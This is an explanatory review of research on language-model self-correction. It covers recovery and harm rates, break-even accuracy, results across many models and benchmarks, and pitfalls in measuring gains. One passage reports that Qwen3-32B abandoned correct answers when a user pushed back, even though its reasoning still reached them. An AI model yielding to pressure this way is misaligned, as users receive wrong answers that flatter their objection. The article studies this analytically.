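Let A be the initial accuracy, here 230/1,319 = 17.4%. The second pass corrects a fraction R of the initially wrong answers, which adds (1 − A)R to the accuracy, and makes a fraction H of the initially right answers wrong, which subtracts AH.

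change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is 0.8256 × 0.3499 − 0.1744 × 0.1913, a gain of about 25.5 points. The counts give the same result, since (381 − 44)/1,319 is 25.5%. Accuracy alone would show the gain but not that the second pass turned almost one in five right answers wrong.

Some papers report harmful changes as a share of all questions, which can make them look rare. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.5% of 200 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But only 11% of its first answers were right, so its harm rate, the share of right answers it made wrong, was 77%. Its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it also fixed 12% of its many wrong answers.

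### The break-even accuracy

Whether a second pass helps also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a model with Llama-3.1-8B's two rates started at 90%, the change would be 0.10 × 0.350 − 0.90 × 0.191, a loss of about 13.7 points. It would have few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to damage. The change is zero when

A = R / (R + H) = 0.350 / 0.541 = 65%

The second pass raises accuracy if the model's first-pass accuracy is below this level and lowers it if above. The example assumes that the rates stay the same as first-pass accuracy rises, but a model that knows a subject better will probably also overturn fewer right answers.

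Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, state the same condition as a rule. A model should revise only when

R / H > A / (1 − A)

Dividing both sides of (1 − A)R > AH by (1 − A)H gives the rule R/H > A/(1 − A). The paper first appeared in April 2026 as *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, where R is called the "error correction rate" and H the "error introduction rate". The rule is harder to meet for more accurate models. At 50% accuracy, R only has to exceed H, but at 90% it has to be more than 9 times as large, and at 99% more than 99 times.

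Liu and Meng tested models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. Only three models avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini ended where it started. GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (Liu and Meng put the number of models at seven, but this list has eight.)

A harm rate of 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that didn't. This can't be a general threshold, because Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points with a harm rate of 19.1%. The 0.5% figure is close to what the rule predicts for models that are nearly always right. For a model with 95% accuracy and a 10% recovery rate, the break-even harm rate is 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.95, or 0.53%.

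Liu and Meng also tried a "verify-first" prompt on GPT-4o-mini. It lowered the harm rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A harm rate of 2% can't remove more than two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the threshold. The prompt prevented damage but produced hardly any net gain, and Liu and Meng suspect that raising the recovery rate takes further training.

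### Confidence and critique

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same two rates to describe confidence and critique. Confidence is the ability to keep a right answer, and its level equals 1 − H. Critique is the ability to fix a wrong answer, and its score equals R. They tested 11 models with a second pass that only asked the question again. The table gives five of the GSM8K results in percent, with H and the break-even accuracy calculated from the published rates.

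| Model | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | H | R | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 58 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 4.4 | 33.8 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9 | 92.4 | 0.6 | 14.5 | 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 88 |

A second pass leaves accuracy unchanged for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo when their initial accuracy is about 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below that level and gained 2.7 points, while GPT-4 Turbo started above it and lost 1.5. The difference therefore doesn't show that the older model was much better at revising.

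Qwen2.5-7B rarely changed an answer, while Llama3-8B changed many, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Larger models from the same two families behaved much like the small ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to similar training data.

A prompt can make a model more critical or more confident, but improving one rate usually worsened the other. Averaged over GSM8K, the exam questions of MMLU and the yes/no questions of BoolQ, Llama3-8B had a recovery rate of 29.3% and a harm rate of 9.1%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised these to 48.7% and 32.2%, while one that encouraged confidence lowered them to 14.6% and 3.8%. Showing the model examples of kept or corrected answers had similar effects. Fine-tuning improved both rates when Yang and colleagues trained models on questions paired with a right or wrong first answer.

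They also propose a single score that adjusts for initial accuracy:

relative self-correction score = (revised accuracy − A²) / (2A − 2A²)

The score depends on A, the model's accuracy on the first pass. A model scores 0 if, on the second pass, it keeps a right answer with probability A and never fixes a wrong one, and it scores 1 if it keeps every right answer and fixes a wrong one with probability A. A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B scores 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.37.

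Yang and colleagues found only scores between 0 and 1, but Llama-3.1-8B's result in the 29-model study gives a score of about 1.4. Its recovery rate of 35.0% is twice its initial accuracy, which is odd because a model that merely tried again should be right about as often as before. The closely related Llama3-8B got 71.0% right on its first attempt, so the test conditions, such as how a program extracted the answers, probably explain much of Llama-3.1-8B's low initial accuracy and therefore much of its large gain.

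### Repeated rounds

A developer may also ask for a third or fourth revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model what happens if R and H stay the same in every round. Let A_t be the accuracy after t rounds:

A_t = (1 − H) × A_(t−1) + R × (1 − A_(t−1))

Let U be the break-even accuracy, R / (R + H). Subtracting U from both sides gives

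A_t − U = (1 − R − H) × (A_(t−1) − U)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from U by the same factor. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, U is 65% and the factor is 0.46. The table shows the predicted accuracy in percent. The last row assumes that a program with the answer key stops revision once an answer is right, which makes H zero.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
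| Start at 17.4% | 17.4 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Start at 90% | 90.0 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Start at 17.4%, with answer key | 17.4 | 46.3 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 85.3 | 90.4 |

A model whose accuracy starts above U falls towards it, even though Yang and colleagues call U an upper bound. They confirmed this on Llama3-8B by setting the initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and the final accuracy was always about the same. So if the first revision lowers accuracy, further rounds should lower it more, according to their theory.

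With the answer key, accuracy approaches 100% for any recovery rate above zero. A method tested with the key can therefore look very effective even if the model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round on eight models and eight datasets, and the predicted curves closely matched the results of five actual rounds. This is a little surprising, because one would expect models to fix the easy errors first and then run out of them. The rates may have stayed steady because the model saw only its latest answer and each round also turned some right answers into new errors. The researchers warn that the real process may be more complex than their formula, and they tested the formula only on intrinsic self-correction.

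### Results from 29 open models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* covers models with up to 123 billion parameters on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). The second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

| Model and task | First accuracy (%) | R (%) | H (%) | Break-even (%) | Change (points) |
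|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 94 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 40.1 | 3.3 | 92 | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2 | 26.5 | 3.4 | 89 | +7.3 |

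Llama-3.1-70B fixed the same share of its errors on BoolQ as Llama-3.1-8B did on GSM8K, and it changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because its initial accuracy was above its break-even level. High initial accuracy probably explains many of the losses on BoolQ, where 27 of the 28 models started above 80%.

Gains as large as Llama-3.1-8B's were unusual. In 17 of the 28 combinations on GSM8K, accuracy changed by less than one point. One reason is that some instructions made the first answer the default. Olmo-3-7B got the same 533 questions right before and after the second pass, which reflects the default more than the model's judgement.

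Accuracy also collapsed in a few cases. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Guessing would get about half of these yes/no questions right, so the model must have reversed many right answers or failed to give answers the program could read.

A separate experiment compared five instructions on BoolQ, using 11 of the models and the same first answers each time. One neutrally asked the model to double-check, two urged it with increasing force to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one least. Stronger pressure to switch increased harmful changes more than useful ones. The study gives no margins of error for these averages, but their direction fits the trade-off Yang and colleagues found with their prompts.

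All 29 models have open weights, and two of the tasks are fairly easy for current systems. The results therefore don't show how often a second pass would help the strongest commercial models, or what it would do on hard problems.

### Revising only some answers

Because the useful and harmful changes occur on different questions, a developer could try to revise only the answers that need it. The 29-model study tested a gate, a small classifier that decides whether to request a second pass based on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, the length of the text and whether the answer has the right format.

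| Model and task | Keep first answer (%) | Always revise (%) | Use the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

A fair test compares the gate with both keeping every first answer and revising every answer. Compared only with the first answers, the gate seems to add 26 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but revising everything would have added almost as many. If the two sets of counts come from the same run, the gate let through 369 of the 381 recoveries and 24 of the 44 harmful changes. It therefore blocked 20 harmful changes and 12 recoveries, a net gain of 0.6 points over revising everything.

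The gate helped Qwen2.5-7B much more on BoolQ, where it turned an 8.5-point loss into a 5.2-point gain. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it removed the entire benefit of revision.

The study then chose one of the three policies for each combination of model and task. It chose the gate for 24 of 28 models on BoolQ, but for only 11 of 28 on GSM8K. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers. The median reduction in revision text was 56.5% on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause.

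*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* describes these results as exploratory. The surviving records don't show that every gate was tuned on questions separate from those used to score it, so some gains may be overstated. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, which a developer may not have for a new task.

### Where revision helps and where it harms

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on commonsense questions, mathematics and programming, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Eight of the methods need no extra training, though some of them consult outside sources such as a search engine.

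Average accuracy across those eight methods, where results exist, rose by 11.0 points on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, 4.4 on AQUA's algebra questions and 2.9 on MATH. It fell by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on everyday commonsense questions. The paper's own averages are higher on most tasks, apparently because they leave out the weakest method.

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction helps most on complex tasks. Their results are consistent with this, but the largest gain was on GPQA, where the models initially scored only 18.6%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would get 25%. As with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, something other than hard reasoning may have lowered the starting score.

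The weakest method was a version of Reflexion without external tools, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points, while Reflexion with tools raised it by 3.4. Asking a model to reason step by step brought GSM8K accuracy to 92.0%, close to the 92.2% of the best correction method, but lowered programming scores by 12.6 points. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tasks and took more time.

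*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* suggests that where revision works depends on how easily a model can check an answer, as well as on the difficulty of the task. In its Boolean satisfiability task, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Across five models, the second pass removed an average of 66% of the errors on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without losing any right answers, although the same model overturned 77% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam.

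The researchers also compared 23 types of question from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how much reasoning each type required and how easy its answers were to check. Average gains rose with both ratings, with rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which involve matching people and attributes from a list of clues, but fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where a model has little to check its answer against. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings come from models and the correlations were weaker for most of the individual models tested. It fits an observation in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that prompting alone can work when a response splits into parts that a model can check separately.

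A model that changes most of its answers on a second pass can score higher or lower afterward. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues on the second pass, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without extended reasoning on 1,025 text-only problems in college-level materials science, where checking an answer requires almost as much knowledge as solving the problem. The second pass made 342 answers worse and 233 better. These counts imply a harm rate of about 10% and a recovery rate of about 14%, which give a break-even accuracy near 58%. The models started above that, at about 67%, and lost 2.1 points.

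In 69.6% of the harmful changes, the model had criticised a correct answer for a mistake it didn't contain. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. Accuracy fell most on easy problems, by 2.6 points compared with 1.1 on hard ones, because more of the initial answers to easy problems were correct. Four of the five models became more accurate when they were allowed to run Python code instead.

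### Correction or just another attempt

A revised answer can be right because the model found its mistake or because it had another chance. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tried to distinguish the two with an open-ended task. Eight models had to write trick questions for a psychological test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying items from existing tests. Each model wrote four questions in each of eight sessions. Three of the models also graded the questions, and a question failed if any grader found that it broke a rule.

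For each question it failed, the model wrote an explanation and some advice for itself, then tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, so about 27% of the failures became passes. If each retry had the same 23% chance of passing as a first attempt, the pass rate would have been 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 40.7%. Trying again could therefore account for most of the gain.

When the models invented questions from scratch, retries succeeded less often than first attempts (13% compared with 17%). When they looked for existing trick questions, retries succeeded more often (44% compared with 29%), possibly because learning that a question had failed helped the model rule out a known item.

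Of the retries that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as before. About 75% would have done so by chance, because a few kinds of failure were so common. A plain request to replace the failed question worked about as well as two of the three forms of written reflection. Models marketed for reasoning had no advantage.

The models were told which questions had failed, so the experiment doesn't test intrinsic self-correction. Only failed questions got a second pass, so the harm rate was zero by design and the pass rate couldn't fall. The graders' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of two graduate students (kappa = 0.54).

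### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that stronger models were worse at fixing their mistakes, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li tested the models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and put only the wrong answers through a second pass.

| Model | First accuracy (%) | Errors | Noticed the error (%) | Corrected it (%) | 95% interval |
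|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0 | 30 | 57 | 16.7 | 6 to 35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10 | 29.1 | 22 to 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 82 | 26.8 | 20 to 34 |

Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, whereas most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic. The idea is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, so these results may be unreliable.

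The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, and its interval overlaps with both of the others. The models also revised different problems. DeepSeek got 94% of the problems right, and the ones it missed were hard, while many of GPT-3.5's errors were on problems that DeepSeek would have solved on the first try. A low recovery rate on harder problems doesn't mean a weaker ability to correct errors. Comparing that ability would require each model to revise mistakes on the same problems.

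Larger studies don't show a consistent pattern either. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo corrected fewer errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, but Llama3-70B corrected slightly more than Llama3-8B. These models are all old now, and the errors that newer models still make may be different.

Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10% of its errors when asked whether its solution was correct, yet it corrected 29% when asked to check and revise it. It may have solved some problems from scratch without identifying the mistake. After up to three rounds of checking and solving again, Claude 3 Haiku had corrected 61% of its errors, GPT-3.5 68% and DeepSeek 20%. It is hard to infer everyday performance from these figures because Li didn't test how many correct answers the same prompts would have changed to wrong ones.

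### Optimistic and sceptical readings

On the optimistic reading, the early studies got poor results mostly because they used badly chosen tasks and prompts. Models can make large gains with almost no harm when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. A verify-first prompt can remove the harm, and fine-tuning can improve both rates. A developer can also measure A, R and H for a particular task and skip the second pass if it isn't worthwhile.

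On the sceptical reading, the largest gains come from models whose first answers were suspiciously poor, and much of the rest comes from having another attempt. Recent models still have trouble recognising their own correct answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* describes a test in which models wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems and then picked one. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. Gemini-3.5-flash had a similar gap. Picking a solution and revising one are different tasks, but both require the model to judge its own work.

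There is good evidence that a second pass improves answers on tasks where they are easy to check, and that it does not reliably do so where checking takes the same knowledge as solving. Strong models often leave so little room for improvement that a second pass may not be worth the extra compute. A model that is right 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points.

Measuring such small effects takes a large test. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and then fixes 10 of its 50 errors. Its recovery rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34%. Even with a harm rate of exactly 1%, the second pass could be doing anything from lowering accuracy by 0.4 points to raising it by 0.7. The formula also gives a recovery and a harmful change equal weight, which won't suit every use.

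## Checking that a measured gain comes from better reasoning

A second pass can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. For example, the program that reads the answers may have failed on some of the first answers, or the review prompt may contain an instruction that the first prompt lacked. The checks below start with those that use stored answers, then move to those that need new ones.

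### Answers the scoring program can't read

Most benchmarks use a program that looks for the final answer in a set format, such as a number after a marker, and scores the response as wrong if it finds none. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem but runs out of tokens before it writes "20" after the marker. If it writes the marker and the number on the second pass, the response counts as a recovery, although the model hasn't corrected any reasoning.

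*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits a change in accuracy into three parts to separate such cases from real corrections. One of these, the content part, covers only questions on which the program could read both answers.

change in accuracy = content part + format recovery − format loss

Here is an example with 1,000 questions.

| First answer | Revised answer | Questions | Effect (points) | Part |
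|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | Right | 60 | +6.0 | Format recovery |
| Right | Unreadable | 10 | −1.0 | Format loss |
| Readable but wrong | Right | 20 | +2.0 | Content |
| Right | Readable but wrong | 25 | −2.5 | Content |

Accuracy rises by 4.5 points overall, but changes in the content of the answers lower it by 0.5 points. The usual method would count 80 recoveries, including 60 answers that were initially unreadable.

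The content part may differ from the effect on reasoning, because nobody knows what the unreadable answers would have been. If all 60 answers were real corrections and the 10 lost answers were still right but unreadable, the true effect is +5.5 points. If the 60 had been right all along and the 10 had become wrong, it is −1.5 points.

Chen, Qu and Wang applied the split to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, which they call cells. They used Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. In the 12 cells where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, the format effect exceeded the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. The table shows the changes in five of the cells, in points. ARC is a set of science exam questions, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

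| Model and task | Total change | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |

The two smallest models often changed readable answers, mostly for the worse. The larger ones rarely changed a readable answer outside trivia and programming, so the second pass did almost nothing except give them another chance to state an answer.

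The wording of the prompts could reverse the result. The first version showed the answer format with a bracketed placeholder, which some models copied instead of filling in, and its review prompt encouraged long answers that hit the token limit. The second pass lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points with these prompts but raised it by 1.0 point once they were repaired. The content part of the change was −0.3 with both versions, but for the 2B model on the same task it went from −9.0 with the old prompts to −2.3 with the new ones.

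The researchers then tested whether the unreadable answers had hidden unchanged ones. They kept the text of both answers, added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and let the model continue only with a valid option letter, or with digits on GSM8K. This made every answer readable. If format explains a gain, the total change should shrink to the content part. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU it shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, which closes 67% of the gap to the content part of 0.8. The median was 71% for the six cells in which at least 8% of the first answers had been unreadable. (The paper's text mentions eight cells and its abstract 14, but the median fits only these six.)

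Chen, Qu and Wang conclude that format was the main cause of the apparent gains but not the only one. The 4B and 9B models kept gains of about 5 points on MMLU that the content part doesn't explain. Revision may have repaired some of the unreadable answers, or the added phrase may have led the models to settle on an answer. The researchers hadn't preregistered the study, and they chose to exclude cells using a cut-off of 25% unreadable answers after seeing the first results. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained 8.0 to 27.5 points with a content part of zero, but 22% to 49% of their first answers were unreadable, which makes it hard to tell how well they revise.

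An assessor should report the share of unreadable answers before and after revision. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which tested 29 models, counts unreadable answers as wrong, but the stored answers could be rechecked for only two models. Llama-3.1-8B was not one of them, and its large gain on GSM8K may come partly from format.

### Reasoning cut off by a token limit

One of the two rechecked models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had 1,024 tokens for its reasoning on each GSM8K problem. It hit that limit in 650 of its 1,319 first traces and 546 of its revised ones, and then had to answer anyway. Many of its 27 recoveries and 31 harmful changes therefore come from interrupted reasoning, so they don't show what the model would have done if it had finished.

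A limit like this can also produce a false gain, because a second pass gives the model more room to finish a calculation. A large share of traces ending exactly at the limit is a sign of this problem. Raising the limit until few traces reach it removes the problem. If that takes too much compute, the assessor can compare the second pass with a single pass that has twice the limit.

### Answers leaked by the key

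Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that several published gains depended on an answer key. After each round, a program compared the model's answer with the key and stopped the revision if it was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers ran up to two rounds with this rule, then two rounds in which the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

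| Model and task | First answer (%) | Revised, key decides when to stop (%) | Revised, no key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Random guessing can produce much of such a gain. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, replacing each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random choice among the other four raises accuracy from 75.8% to 81.9%. A second round, with three options left, raises it to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. A study that uses the answer key to decide when to stop revision should include this guessing as a control or, better, run the method again without the key.

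These scores come from models that predate reasoning models, and developers have since trained models to revise their answers. The 29-model study cites two such methods, SCoRe and S2R, which use reinforcement learning to teach a model to check and correct its own answers. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen and colleagues found that many ordinary models failed to reject an error planted in their own reasoning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected it every time, though they ran only 10 to 13 trials per condition. The 2023 results therefore don't show that current models can't correct themselves. The control is still necessary because using an answer key to protect right answers inflates any model's measured gain.

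### A weak first prompt

A second pass can also score higher because the first prompt left out part of the task. Huang and colleagues found an example in *Self-Refine*, where a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step asked the model to check for missing ones. In the original study, the share of concepts included rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

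The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found the same weakness in other studies. Some studies of harmful text asked the model for harmless wording only when it revised its answer. For some tasks, *Self-Refine* gave the model wrong or unsuitable examples for its first answer and suitable ones for the correction.

To check whether a gain comes from better reasoning, an assessor can add to the first prompt any instructions, examples and format rules that appear only in the review prompt. If the gain then disappears, it came from that extra information.

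### A leading review prompt

A request to "find the problems with your answer" implies that there are some, so a model may change a right answer. In 2023, Llama-2 answered 62.0% of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. After one round of self-correction, its accuracy was 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain, but 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems, even though that prompt also included a statement that the answer could be correct.

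Small changes in wording also affect error detection. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to review its reasoning in five ways that meant nearly the same thing. Depending on the wording, the model explicitly corrected the error planted in its reasoning on 10% to 33% of 30 problems.

Pressure from a user can change a model's answer without changing its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which the reasoning model Qwen3-32B gave up a right answer after a user pushed back. On three sets of questions, the model's reasoning trace still reached the right answer in about half of these cases. A harm rate measured by pushing back on right answers therefore partly reflects how readily the model gives in.

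An assessor should test several wordings of the follow-up prompt, at least one of them neutral, on the same set of right and wrong first answers. Right answers should be included because, in the 29-model study, more forceful requests to switch mostly led models to change more right answers to wrong ones.

### The same computation spent on independent answers

Revising an answer takes more computation than generating it once. With three rounds of revision, *Self-Refine* calls the model seven times. An alternative is to use that computation to generate independent answers to the same question and choose the most common one, which is called self-consistency. A revision method that beats the first answer but not self-consistency may be a poor use of the extra computation.

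Huang and colleagues applied this comparison to a debate method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers. The debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses, while a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A vote among only three scored 82.5%, so comparing the debate with three answers would have made it look slightly better than voting.

Two methods can generate the same number of responses but use very different numbers of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) therefore counted every token a method generated, including criticism and reflections. For the baseline, Mirzaei collected 16 independent solutions per question, repeatedly drew a random subset of them and took the vote. Subsets of different sizes give a curve of accuracy against tokens used, and each method has to score above the curve at its own token count. If one solution takes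 300 tokens and three rounds of self-criticism take 1,600, the fair comparison is with a vote among about five solutions.

Mirzaei compared seven methods on three open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics datasets. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods were reliably worse in ten, all of which required the model to inspect its own output. On the largest model, *Self-Refine* and a version of *Reflexion* that always retried still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

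One test compared two ways of choosing a final answer from the same eight solutions written by a model. Either the model picked the solution it judged best, or a program took the most common answer. The program's choice scored higher by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points with the largest, differences too small to rule out chance. The disadvantage of letting the model choose may well disappear in stronger models.

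The published version of *Reflexion* retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. Mirzaei also found that the smallest model judged every answer right, so the method never retried. It still scored well for the resources it used, because a single attempt uses few. A score alone would hide this failure, so an assessor should also report how often a method revised its answers.

Reasoning models may behave differently. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Independent solutions did better than successive revisions on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and on programming tasks. Voting among the revisions didn't close the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt didn't lower accuracy, which suggests that prompt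 length wasn't the cause. A lack of exploration was more likely, because the models reasoned less when the prompt included an earlier solution and sometimes repeated that solution word for word. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its earlier solution.

However, Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not the computation, and the independent solutions used more computation because the revisions contained less reasoning. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) matched computation and reports the opposite result, that successive reasoning beat a vote in gpt-oss, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 models. The evidence is fairly consistent for small ordinary models, but the question is still open for reasoning models.

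A majority vote can supply the initial answer for a method to revise, as well as the baseline for comparison. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a majority vote over 16 answers from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They replaced the winning answer only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even perfect selection among them would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

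Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. Running programs that the model wrote worked better. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made none wrong. Help from a stronger model improved a weaker model's vote, but Ma and Zhang found no advantage over using the stronger model alone. A study that combines two models should therefore compare the result with the better model alone.

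A vote isn't always the strongest baseline. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested two very small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. In all 12 settings, a hypothetical rule that made the right choice every time between voting and keeping the single answer did better than always voting, with less than a third of the computation. No real system has such a rule, but the result means that voting replaced some right answers with wrong ones. For small models, an assessor should also report the single-answer result.

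When self-correction loses to a vote, it was a worse use of computation, but the model may still have corrected some of its errors. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found its most consistent gains on tasks with easily checked answers but didn't test voting, so those gains show that revision helped, but not that it was the best option.

### Judges that miss or invent corrections

When a language model judges whether errors have been corrected, its mistakes affect the score. Suppose a model corrected 20 of 100 errors, and the judge counts 90% of those corrections but also counts 10% of the 80 uncorrected errors as corrected. The score would then be 26 corrections instead of 20.

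reported rate = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

With 60 real corrections, the same judge would produce a rate of 58%. It therefore overstates low rates and understates high ones, making models look more alike. An assessor can estimate the judge's two error rates by having people label a sample of credited and uncredited cases.

Chen and colleagues report in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that their judge matched a set of hand labels perfectly and that a second judge agreed with it at a kappa of 0.84. Judges that agree can still make the same mistake. The definition of a correction also matters, because this judge gave no credit for silent corrections.

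Sometimes the program that reads the verdict is at fault. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched for the word "CORRECT" first, so it read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". It scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 100% on 200 trivia questions. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers. Checking the verdicts for impossible totals takes a minute and requires no new labels.

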